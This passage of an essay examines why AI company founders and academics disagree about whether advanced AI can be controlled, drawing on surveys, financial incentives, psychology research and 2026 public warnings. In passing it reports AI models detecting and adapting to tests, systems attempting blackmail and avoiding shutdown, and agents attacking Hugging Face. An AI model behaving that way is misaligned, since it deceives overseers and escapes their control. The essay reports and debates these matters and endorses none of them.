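O'Donovan and colleagues object to the way the 2023 survey asked about extinction. They say that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

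AI Impacts replies that worried people had little opportunity to distort the result. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people wouldn't have known to expect questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so not many can have left in protest. The strongest evidence is that the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, since enthusiasts for AI safety can't have produced that figure.

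AI Impacts also criticises its critics' methods, including their response rate, which it puts at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey. O'Donovan and colleagues give their rate as 7.6%. Both figures for their survey are right, but they count different things. Of the 99,516 people invited, 7.6% started the survey, 5.3% finished it, and 4.3% gave answers that the researchers analysed. The great majority of people invited didn't take part, which is also true of the 2023 survey.

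Much of the apparent conflict arises because the questions differ. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation. The 2023 survey suggests that many did. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, 86% of respondents said that the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. Headlines about a 5% chance of extinction and headlines about the 3% who worry most about it could both accurately describe the same people.

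Wording affects the answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but they gave the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone should take 69 years longer. An earlier study found an even larger effect among members of the public, whose estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when they were first shown the odds of some rare events. AI Impacts doubts that its respondents meant such tiny numbers, because someone who thought the risk was negligible would more naturally have answered 0% or 1% than 5%.

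Who is surveyed matters at least as much. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to an adapted version of the extinction question from the audience of an event at Harvard. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers of 2023. The organisers had changed the wording slightly, and more than two years had passed, but the main reason for the gap is probably that people who attend a talk on AI and extinction are unusually worried about it. Bias can also work in the other direction. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

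A more basic weakness of the surveys is that their questions measure views about control poorly. AI Impacts concedes that combining extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" makes it unclear which of them people had in mind. If AI systems took over every government but treated people kindly, some respondents would presumably count that as disempowerment and others wouldn't. The statement that people can "always just turn off" a misbehaving AI is so strong that it is easy to reject. An engineer who thought an off switch would work 99 times in 100 could reasonably disagree with it. Agreeing with it also doesn't show any confidence that people could direct an AI system or understand what it was doing. A better survey would ask separately about stopping, instructing and overseeing AI, and would specify how capable the AI was.

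### Trust in companies

Experts at universities and private companies differed most in their confidence in companies. Pew Research Center found that 60% of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies. The experts who responded may not represent the field, but the 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. It would be nearly three standard errors even if only 50 of the 1,013 experts had worked for companies and several hundred for universities.

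The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so this difference isn't simply about how much each trusts powerful institutions. It also isn't a disagreement about whether control is possible, since a professor could believe that a careful company could control its AI but that most companies won't take enough care. Almost two in five of the company experts also had little or no confidence in companies.

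## Why confidence differs

In the surveys of 2023 and 2024, company and university researchers gave much the same answers about losing control of AI, so whatever makes some founders confident doesn't seem to affect everyone in the industry. People have attributed founders' confidence to their money, their temperament, their rivals and what they know. Almost any of these explanations can fit a single quotation, so a better test is whether an explanation also fits the other people it should apply to.

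### Money

Founders own a great deal of stock in companies that might be worth much less if people came to believe that nobody can control AI. Anthropic had to publish its founders' holdings before its initial public offering in November 2026. Each of the seven founders held about 240 million shares and planned to sell 3,378,378 of them, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Dario Amodei kept about 237.3 million, worth $19.7 billion at the offer price of $83, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reported that the share price closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $82.79 by 25 November. Amodei therefore lost about $3.4 billion on paper in six days.

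Sums like these could tempt a founder to sound reassuring. They could also change what he believes, since people are slow to accept a conclusion that would mean giving up their life's work. But Sloan reports in *Anthropic founders' combined wealth jumps to $166 bn after record IPO* that the founders have agreed not to sell more shares for up to a year. All seven have also pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave Amodei with about $3.9 billion at the offer price. The pledges aren't binding, though, and a founder who keeps his may still want the stock to rise so that he has more to give.

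If money makes people confident, it should affect employees too. At the end of September, Anthropic's staff had paper gains of $119 billion on their stock options, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic's $1.5tn IPO puts seven co-founders on path to $20bn fortunes each*. Anthropic hasn't disclosed what individual employees hold, but its head of alignment science, Hubinger, presumably shares in those gains. He still puts the risk of extinction above 10%, and wrote in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

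Amodei and Musk fit this explanation least well. In September 2025, Amodei gave a 25% chance that AI would go "really, really badly", according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. His figure included misuse and social upheaval as well as loss of control, but it is still a surprising estimate from the head of an AI company. Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in 2026 at a value of $1.7 trillion, yet Musk supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

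CBS News has reported that some people in Silicon Valley say Amodei exaggerates the risks to help his business, though he says his concerns are genuine. Alarm may well help sell a brand built on safety. But if money explains a founder's view whether he is confident or alarmed, nothing he says could count against that explanation.

Anthropic's filing leaves open whether the alarm is sincere. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while SpaceX used 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But companies have to disclose risks to investors, and a full warning gives them some protection if investors later sue. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing understates the danger, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and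 treats alignment mostly as a routine problem. The warnings also didn't deter many buyers, and Anthropic sold its shares for $83 after expecting $70 to $78. If founders lose so little by raising the alarm, doing so is weaker evidence of sincerity than it first appears.

Coxon's resignation cost him more, because he left Anthropic after four months and his stock would have begun to vest after six, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. The story came from Mills (2026), who interviewed him for Axios and reported it in *Scoop*. He still owns stock in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused both companies of recklessness. Money is therefore a poor explanation for his alarm. He also says that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press have told him privately that they are afraid. If that is true, money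 may affect what people at these companies say more than it affects what they believe.

### Selection

Someone who thinks nobody can control advanced AI has little reason to start a company to build it. Founders could therefore be more confident than other researchers even if founding a company never changed anyone's mind. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 researchers think control is possible and 500 think it isn't. If 2% of the first group and 0.2% of the second start companies, ten founders will be confident and one won't. In this example, 91% of founders are confident, compared with half of all researchers.

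This explanation doesn't require anyone to be dishonest or biased. It predicts that founders were already confident before they had a company, as LeCun was, and that people who lose confidence will tend to leave, as Hinton and Coxon did. Such departures raise average confidence within the companies and add to their critics, even though no one who stayed has changed their mind.

Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and couldn't be trusted with such a powerful technology. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community. So the company attracted people who were more worried than most but believed that careful developers could make a difference. This kind of selection would produce founders who sound like Amodei, alarmed about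 AI in general but hopeful about AI built with care.

Some of Anthropic's former allies no longer share that hope. Steven Adler, who used to research safety at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. These researchers have much the same background as Anthropic's early staff, so a background in AI safety doesn't determine which side someone takes.

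Selection doesn't explain Musk's case well, since he started a second AI company despite his own warnings. Altman has become more willing to accept limits on AI since 2023 while running the same company. Selection can account for how confident founders were when they started, but it does little to explain later changes like his.

### Overconfidence

People who start businesses tend to think well of their chances. In 1988, the management researchers Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg published a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners. Of these, 81% put their chance of success at seven in ten or better, and 33% thought success was certain. Only 39% gave other businesses like their own a chance of seven in ten or better. Owners who were poorly prepared were about as optimistic as those who were well prepared.

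Many new businesses fail, so the third of new owners who felt certain can't all have been right, though these answers alone don't show which ones were wrong. The gap between 81% and 39% is more relevant to AI, because it suggests that owners had more faith in themselves than in their line of business. A founder who thinks the same way might believe that AI is dangerous in most people's hands but safe in his own.

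The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested something similar with an experiment in 1999. In each round, every player decided privately whether to enter a market with room for a set number of winners. The best-ranked entrants shared $50, each of the other entrants lost $10, and anyone who stayed out neither gained nor lost. With room for c winners and E entrants, where E is at least c, the entrants' combined profit was:

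50 − 10 × (E − c)

The entrants made a profit as a group if there were fewer than five losers, and a loss if there were more than five. In some rounds chance decided the ranking, and in others it depended on how well players did at puzzles or trivia. More people entered when the ranking depended on skill.

The effect was strongest when Camerer and Lovallo had told volunteers in advance that skill would affect their earnings. In the skill rounds of these sessions, so many people entered that entrants lost money on average. Players often expected the average entrant to lose but entered anyway, apparently because they thought they would do better. The volunteers had come because they thought they were good at such games, but they overlooked that everyone else had come for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this mistake "reference group neglect".

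Musk and Altman helped set up OpenAI partly because they worried about Google's lead in AI, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they worried about its leaders. Each group may have been right that it was more careful than the developers it worried about, but it then had to compete with other people who had entered the field because they thought they were the careful ones.

The psychologist Ellen Langer reported in 1975 that people can feel in control of pure chance. In one of her studies, office workers bought lottery tickets for a dollar. Some chose their own ticket and others were given one. When she later asked how much they would sell the ticket for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others wanted $1.96, though every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer called this an "illusion of control" and argued that it is encouraged by choice, competition,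 familiarity and involvement, all of which are a large part of an AI founder's work.

Unlike people playing a lottery, developers influence how an AI system behaves when they train it. Francesca Gino, Zachariah Sharek and Don Moore found in 2011 that people overestimated their control when they had little of it and underestimated it when they had a lot. Whether founders overestimate their control therefore depends on how much they have, which is the point in dispute.

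None of these studies looked at people running companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars or asked about controlling a technology. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg asked about business success, and a founder can be too optimistic about his profits but realistic about the risk to humanity. The losing players in Camerer and Lovallo's experiment also bore their own losses, whereas a developer who lost control of a superintelligence would harm everyone. The research is a reason to distrust a founder who says his company will be more careful than the rest, but a weaker reason to doubt that control is possible at all. It also fits Amodei's 25% estimate poorly, unless the true risk is even higher.

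### Competition

A founder can build advanced AI without being confident that it can be controlled, if he thinks someone else will build it anyway and be less careful. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they believe they have to build it themselves despite the risk.

Whether this is a good reason depends on how much another competitor speeds up the race. Suppose the risk of disaster is x if the careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a chance s of getting to superintelligence first, in which case the risk is c. Otherwise a rival gets there first, and the extra competition has raised the rival's risk by d. Joining reduces the overall risk if:

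s × c + (1 − s) × (x + d) < x

Let x be 20%, c be 10% and s be 30%. If the extra competition adds two percentage points to the rivals' risk, joining lowers the overall risk from 20% to 18.4%. If it adds five, joining raises the risk to 20.5%. A founder might sincerely believe it adds only two and be wrong. Whether or not he was right, he would be taking part in something he thought had nearly a one in five chance of ending in disaster.

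If founders reason this way, they should be willing to slow down together but reluctant to do it alone. Anthropic largely fits this pattern. thezvi reads its filing as saying that slowing down has to happen across the industry, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build the next AI. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, as saying that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race" while acknowledging that AI's abilities could outpace safety.

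Anthropic has also made spending commitments that are hard to meet without growing. International Business Times UK reported that the company has committed to about $900.9 billion of spending, mostly on computing, with about $70.7 billion due within a year of 30 September. The latter sum is slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. But Anthropic has more freedom to slow down than talk of a race suggests, at least for a while. It had about $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a pause of some months wouldn't bankrupt it. Investors also couldn't easily force the founders to carry on, since a special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes.

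The belief that someone else will build advanced AI is convenient for people who want to build it themselves. Coxon told Axios that the industry is sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, which people can use to justify pressing on. He said he hadn't personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he was worried about where the pressure would lead.

Competition doesn't explain Huang's confidence. He sells chips to most of the competitors, so he doesn't need to believe that his side must win. He also dismisses the danger instead of treating it as a reason to go first. OpenAI's pauses are also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of this explanation, because the company paused without waiting for its rivals to.

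### Distance from the work

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough". The engineers who built guidance systems had doubts because they knew how many assumptions lay behind the accuracy claims. People who were committed to the missiles but didn't build them, such as the officials who relied on them, saw only the results and were the most certain. Outsiders were the least certain, particularly those who opposed the missiles or supported a rival technology such as bombers. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users sit in a dip between the other two groups.

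O'Donovan and colleagues similarly predict that those closest to AI will be less certain about it than people one step removed. They conclude that the public should be sceptical of anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. This is sensible advice, but it concerns stakes more than distance, and someone who works directly on a technology can also have a large stake in it, as an engineer with stock options does.

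Founders are hard to place on MacKenzie's curve. Huang makes the chips but mostly leaves training the leading models to his customers, so he might count as a committed user, and he is very certain. Hubinger and Coxon worked on the models themselves and have serious doubts. These three fit the curve well. So do the safety researchers in Field's survey, who worked most directly on the problem of control and were the least confident, though there were only seven.

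The trough fits other people badly. It predicts that Narayanan and Kapoor, as outsiders to the companies, will have grave doubts, yet they are among the most confident that people can keep AI under control. LeCun fits the pattern better than he seems to, because he is committed to a rival technology and doubts that language models will ever become very capable. But this doubt makes him more confident about control, because he thinks weak machines are safe.

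In MacKenzie's case, certainty meant believing that the missiles would hit their targets. With AI, someone who is certain that the technology will work may fear it more for that reason. The trough may therefore predict who is sure about what AI will be able to do, without clearly predicting who thinks people can control it.

The available surveys can't test the middle of the curve. O'Donovan and colleagues cite one in which 41% of AI scientists, but only 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI. People near the technology may therefore have more mixed feelings about it, but the comparison leaves out the managers, investors and customers who should be the most certain.

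### Knowledge

Founders can see unreleased models, failed tests and private safety research that outsiders can't, but this access alone doesn't seem to explain their confidence, because Hubinger and Coxon had it too and aren't confident. Private knowledge can evidently make someone more worried. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when they are being tested and take it into account, something he had come to regard as routine.

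The opposite explanation is that academics who worry know the safety arguments better. In Field's survey, respondents who were more familiar with safety research tended to have more doubts about control, and an older survey points in a similar direction. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers in 2019 who had published at two leading AI conferences, and 524 replied. Respondents more familiar with AI safety were more likely to want researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work before publishing it.

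Support for prioritising safety or discussing harms is only loosely connected with control. Zhang and colleagues defined safety broadly, to include making systems more robust and trustworthy, and a researcher could favour discussing harms because of fraud or surveillance. As in Field's survey, the worry may also have come first. The share of researchers who wanted safety to have higher priority rose from 49% in a similar 2016 survey to 68% in 2019, but the definition of safety changed in between.

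People who know the arguments for worrying still disagree about how worried to be, and Amodei is the clearest example. In 2016 he was the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the field's best-known early papers. His co-authors included Christopher Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic with him, and Christiano, who is now much more worried than Amodei sounds. Narayanan and Kapoor also know the case for worrying well, but they reject much of it.

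### Academics' own incentives

Academics have interests too, though they don't usually own billions of dollars of AI stock. A professor who warns of extinction will get more invitations from journalists than one who expects moderate trouble. Some of the donors who fund safety research are especially worried about AI. Zhang and colleagues, for example, acknowledge support from Open Philanthropy and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Tegmark's institute and Bengio's LawZero would find it harder to raise funds if donors stopped believing in the danger.

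Amodei received about $280 million before costs for the shares he sold in the IPO, more than nine times the roughly $30 million that LawZero had for all its work when Bengio described its plans. Reputation may matter more to academics than money. Scholars who are famous for a position find it embarrassing to give up, sceptics as much as pessimists. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, named their newsletter after the claim that AI is a normal technology.

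These incentives don't easily explain why academics such as Hinton and Bengio have doubts. Both became famous for helping to invent the technology they now fear, so it would be more flattering for them to believe it was safe. Hinton also gave up a well-paid job at Google. Bengio has become more hopeful since starting LawZero, although a cynic could say he has to believe in the solution he is raising money for. As with Amodei, incentives could explain either confidence or doubt, so they don't explain much.

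Some academics have an interest in being reassuring. AI companies hire their students, pay for research and employ professors part-time. Jared Kaplan is an associate professor at Johns Hopkins University and a co-founder of Anthropic, with shares that CBS News valued at $19.8 billion. Few academics have nearly as much at stake, but cases like his make it harder to treat universities as neutral.

Part of the apparent gap between founders and academics may come from which academics get public attention, even if that attention never changes what any academic believes. O'Donovan and colleagues complain that a few technology leaders and prominent scientists dominate the public debate. If journalists mostly interview professors with alarming views, academics as a group will look more worried than they are. Hinton's estimates of the risk of extinction, for example, have mostly been well above the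 median academic's in the 2023 survey.

### What an explanation leaves open

Explaining why someone holds a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. If Huang would call the danger "made up" whether or not it was real, his saying so isn't evidence either way about whether the danger is real.

Probability makes this clearer. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that people can control advanced AI, and hears a founder say that they can. How much the reader should change their mind depends on how likely the founder was to say so in each case:

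new odds = old odds × (chance of saying it if true / chance of saying it if false)

If the founder had a 90% chance of making the claim whether or not it was true, the odds stay even. If he had a 90% chance of making it if it was true and a 60% chance if it was false, the odds become 3 to 2, or a 60% probability that it is true. Showing that he had a motive moves the second reader back towards 50%, but can't push the reader below 50% unless he was more likely to make the claim if it was false than if it was true.

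The same reasoning applies to warnings. If a worried professor would have predicted disaster whatever the evidence, the prediction should not change a reader's estimate of the chance of disaster. This only concerns how far to take someone's word, and founders and academics also give reasons that can be judged separately. For example, the chance that a monitor catches a misbehaving agent does not depend on whether the person describing the monitor owns shares in the company.

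## How the disagreement has been described in public

Public accounts of this disagreement tend to describe the people in it more than their arguments. Some commentators say founders are overconfident, while others say they are secretly frightened or exaggerating for profit. Still others say the critics are the problem. These descriptions can't all be true of the same founder, since being overconfident contradicts being secretly frightened.

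### Overconfident builders and worried scientists

Hinton gave the best-known version of this picture in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. Egan's *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* reports his doubts about companies that want people to stay "dominant" over "submissive" AI systems. Hinton said this wouldn't work because the systems would be much smarter than people and would find ways around it. He proposed giving AI maternal instincts instead. According to MacDailyNews' *‘Godfather of AI’ warns artificial general intelligence may arrive years sooner* (2025), he said that "an assistant is someone you can fire," but nobody can fire their mother.

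Hinton elaborated that December in an interview with Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. In what he called the "tech bro view", the founder is the boss and AI is his executive assistant, "probably female". She is much smarter than he is and makes everything work, but he gets the credit. Hinton compared the founder to the captain in *Star Trek*, who says "make it so" and leaves the crew to work out how.

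This is a fair description of what many founders say they want, since Nadella, Altman and Amodei all say people should stay in charge. It is less accurate about how confident they are that people will stay in charge, since Altman and Amodei had signed the statement on extinction two years earlier.

Other founders at the conference didn't match the description either. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and now runs the alignment company Softmax, expected AI systems to keep trying to blackmail people and avoid shutdown. He wanted people and AI to form collaborative relationships. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-founded the AI company World Labs, called Hinton's idea "the wrong way to frame it" because people should never give up their dignity, however powerful a tool becomes.

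Hinton doesn't describe every founder this way. In July 2025 he said that Hassabis "really does understand about the risks", according to Storyboard18's *‘Godfather of AI’ calls out tech giants for downplaying risks* (2025). He told Zhao that Musk and Zuckerberg were irresponsible, but that the other leaders knew the risks and would like to reduce them. By November 2026 he had added Altman to the irresponsible group, saying that Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman "understand the risks" but would "rather have the money", according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

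Calling a founder reckless for building AI he knows is dangerous is different from calling him overconfident for expecting it to obey him. The charge of recklessness fits Musk better, since he has warned about AI for years. OpenAI's pauses are some evidence against calling Altman reckless, though fear of regulators or lawsuits could also explain them.

Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, objects to both of Hinton's images of AI, the mother and the assistant. She thinks the real divide is power, because a small, privileged group in a few companies builds AI, and AI would still serve that group's interests if half of its members were women. Bender and Gebru make a similar complaint. Boran's argument fits what is known about who owns these companies, but it leaves open whether the owners can control what they build.

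### Publicly calm and privately afraid

In July 2025 Hinton also said that many people in big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly". Coxon made a similar charge on 8 September 2026, when he announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model. He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he had heard the same people express fear in private.

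Colleagues at Anthropic backed Jacob Coxon. Evan Hubinger replied that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his own estimate of more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on scalable oversight, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger then explained that he thinks the risk from present models is low, but that he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, as Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reported.

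Executives had already said much of this openly. The Straits Times notes that Musk had put the chance of AI destroying humanity as high as 20%, and Amodei had put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. According to Axios, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said a few days before Coxon resigned that AI was entering a scary, uncontrollable phase. Within days of the resignation, Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*.

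Amodei and Musk had expressed their fears openly. Coxon's charge was about how executives speak, and it could be true even if none of them has lied. An executive might mention a one in four chance of disaster in one interview and sound untroubled in the next ten. Testing the charge would require comparing what the same people say in public and in private, and Coxon's posts don't identify them. Marks's claim can't be tested with the surveys either, because none reports the views of senior staff at the leading companies separately.

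Coxon's posts also limit how widely the description applies. He wrote that at OpenAI, many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which suggests that they had no fear to hide. The description fits Anthropic better, because he said people there understood the stakes well, but he had worked there for only four months. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the safety work was inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he didn't claim that it was fake at either company. He called the race to superintelligence "a hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's Slack. He was optimistic that American laboratories could agree to slow down, but thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

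Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023. Leike's post about leaving OpenAI drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's post drew about one million when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Coxon's post had more than 170 million views by 14 September.

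Lichtenberg thinks the timing made the difference, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier that year. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% said it wasn't a good thing to build them quickly. He also suggests an "availability cascade" as an explanation, using the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for the process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a false claim as easily as a true one, so Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right.

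### Warnings as marketing

Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, doesn't believe the warnings. According to NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet*, he suggested that AI progress may have slowed and its leaders need an excuse, or that they may be making AI sound powerful to raise the value of their companies before going public. Other critics say the companies want regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals, much as LeCun argued in 2023.

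Burry's first explanation looks less plausible now, since three companies released new flagship models in November and METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up. His second is harder to dismiss. Coxon told Mills that "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", but the executives still owned stock. Axios replied to the critics that its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months and found them increasingly "spooked". That is some evidence that the warnings were sincere, but Axios also conceded that they were "impossible to validate or appraise", and sincere warnings could still help to sell shares.

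"The companies say they want regulation," Hinton told NDTV, but they generally oppose any particular regulation that someone suggests. If he is right, that is evidence against the view that they are seeking favourable regulation, and they may want credit for asking for rules more than they want the rules. Amodei's November proposal was more specific than a general call for regulation. Its waiting period would mainly bind the leading developers, because it applies after a company has trained a much more capable model. Its tests and assessments might still be a heavier burden for a small company than for Anthropic.

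Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the companies are acting against their commercial interest. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the danger comes from a narrow class of AI agents that have hacking tools and run unsupervised for long periods, sometimes days. The models behind these agents have lost their safeguards, and little or nothing checks what the agents do. He says ordinary coding agents are different, citing an OpenAI search of tens of millions of records of their work that found no severe incidents.

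Newport believes companies could stop developing the dangerous kind of AI with almost no effect on their expected revenue. Since they carry on, he guesses that many of their leaders and staff believe superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it, and see themselves as prophets, though he admits he isn't certain. His claim about revenue is doubtful, because companies want to sell agents that can work alone for longer, and an agent needs much the same persistence to finish a long programming job as to break into a server. But his narrower point about agents without safeguards is a good one, because few customers need them.

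### Sober industry and "doomers"

"Doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity. People who use it or similar words usually mean that such critics have lost their sense of proportion. On a panel with Hinton in August 2026, Li objected to "doomerism" and "fear-mongering" but also called "total utopian talk" unhelpful, according to Egan (2026) in *Godfather of AI*. President Trump has called the fear of AI a "hoax". Journalists use "doomer" more casually, as when Lichtenberg called Coxon's resignation a "doomer moment".

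In October, Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that he likes Hinton but hates his predictions, and that every one of them has proved wrong. He added that frightening people does society no good and that everyone should be more mature and scientific, the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika reported.

Hinton has both overestimated and underestimated how fast AI would progress. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But he also told Zhao that a decade earlier he would have expected a system that could answer any question, at the level of a not very good expert, to be 30 years away. These mistakes are a reason to be less certain about his estimate of the risk, but they don't show that it is too high.

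Hinton replied to his critics that he isn't predicting a particular event. He said nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. He rejects the label "doomer" and told Zhao that people who are very confident of either a good or a bad outcome are "crazy".

The label also doesn't separate industry from universities. Amodei, Hubinger and Marks have all warned of catastrophe while working for an AI company, whereas Narayanan, a professor, has argued for calm for years. Hinton made the opposite mistake in August 2026 when he said that companies investing in AI have "a vested interest" in telling people it won't go rogue. They may well have one, but within weeks the heads of several of these companies were warning that AI could get out of control.

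### The open letters

The Future of Life Institute published the first of three well-known letters in March 2023. Its signatories said that advanced AI could represent a "profound change in the history of life on Earth". They asked AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, for six months, but none did. Bengio, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the letter, according to Fortune (2023). Musk was setting up xAI at the time, so the signatories included at least one AI founder as well as academics. Altman and Amodei didn't sign it, although both signed the shorter statement on extinction two months later.

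In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed, according to BetaKit, but the heads of the leading American AI companies had not signed at its launch. Of the three letters, this one came closest to dividing founders from academics.

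The statement makes control a condition for building superintelligence, and Nadella and Altman later did the same. They disagree with the signatories mainly about who should decide whether the condition has been met. Neither proposed waiting for broad agreement among scientists, and a ban would take the decision away from their companies.

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came from inside the industry in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, according to Lichtenberg. They asked the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down, so people who disagreed about when to use them could all sign.

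Company leaders were more willing to sign letters that would have restricted them less. Several signed the statement on extinction, which committed them to no specific action, and some signed the request for pacing tools. None of the leading chief executives signed the call for a ban when it appeared. Musk is only a partial exception. He supported a pause in 2023, but it would have held back OpenAI more than the company he was just starting.

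### Reactions to the calls for a slower pace

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, and Altman and Musk soon agreed with him. NDTV observed that the three men had previously disagreed. Until then, journalists could easily present the dispute as one between companies that wanted to build and critics who wanted them to stop. Once the companies were asking for restraint too, journalists had to report on whether their promises were enough. The Straits Times, for example, explained what the companies proposed and how Washington and Beijing had responded, and mentioned only briefly that many people had dismissed such warnings as marketing.

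The essay was only one cause of this change. Coxon's posts had already reached politicians in both American parties. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, according to Lichtenberg. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

Trump became the most prominent opponent of a slowdown. On 14 September he criticised Amodei's call for restraint and blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for public concern about AI, adding that only China was happy about it. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Huang and LeCun also thought a slowdown was unnecessary. Newport, who wrote before Amodei's essay appeared, would stop work on unsupervised agents with hacking tools, which is stricter than what Amodei proposed for them, but he saw less reason to worry about AI in general.

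Others thought voluntary promises were inadequate. Hinton said that oil and asbestos companies would have liked to regulate themselves too, and asked whether tobacco companies should have designed the warnings on their own packets. He argued that releasing a product first and suing its maker later is the wrong approach, citing thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects before regulators understood the danger. In September, Altman said the world should trust OpenAI to do the right thing. In November, Hinton said he didn't trust Altman at all, according to HK01's *諾奬得主AI教父警告：奧特曼與馬斯克等人只顧賺錢 罔顧AI風險*.

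Before Amodei made his promises, some officials had already asked for stronger measures. Volker Türk, the United Nations human rights chief, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on safety in the week of Coxon's resignation, according to Fortune (2026). On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders said it was irresponsible to let AI companies keep making their products more advanced. He and Representative Greg Casar were preparing a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety limits. It would also permanently ban AI that surpasses human intelligence and dissolve companies that broke the law.

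Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a more limited bill. It would require developers of advanced AI to keep the technical ability to switch their models off, and would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown in an emergency. This would protect basic human control as long as the off switch worked. Sanders and Casar would instead prevent companies from building the most capable systems, which would avoid relying on an off switch.

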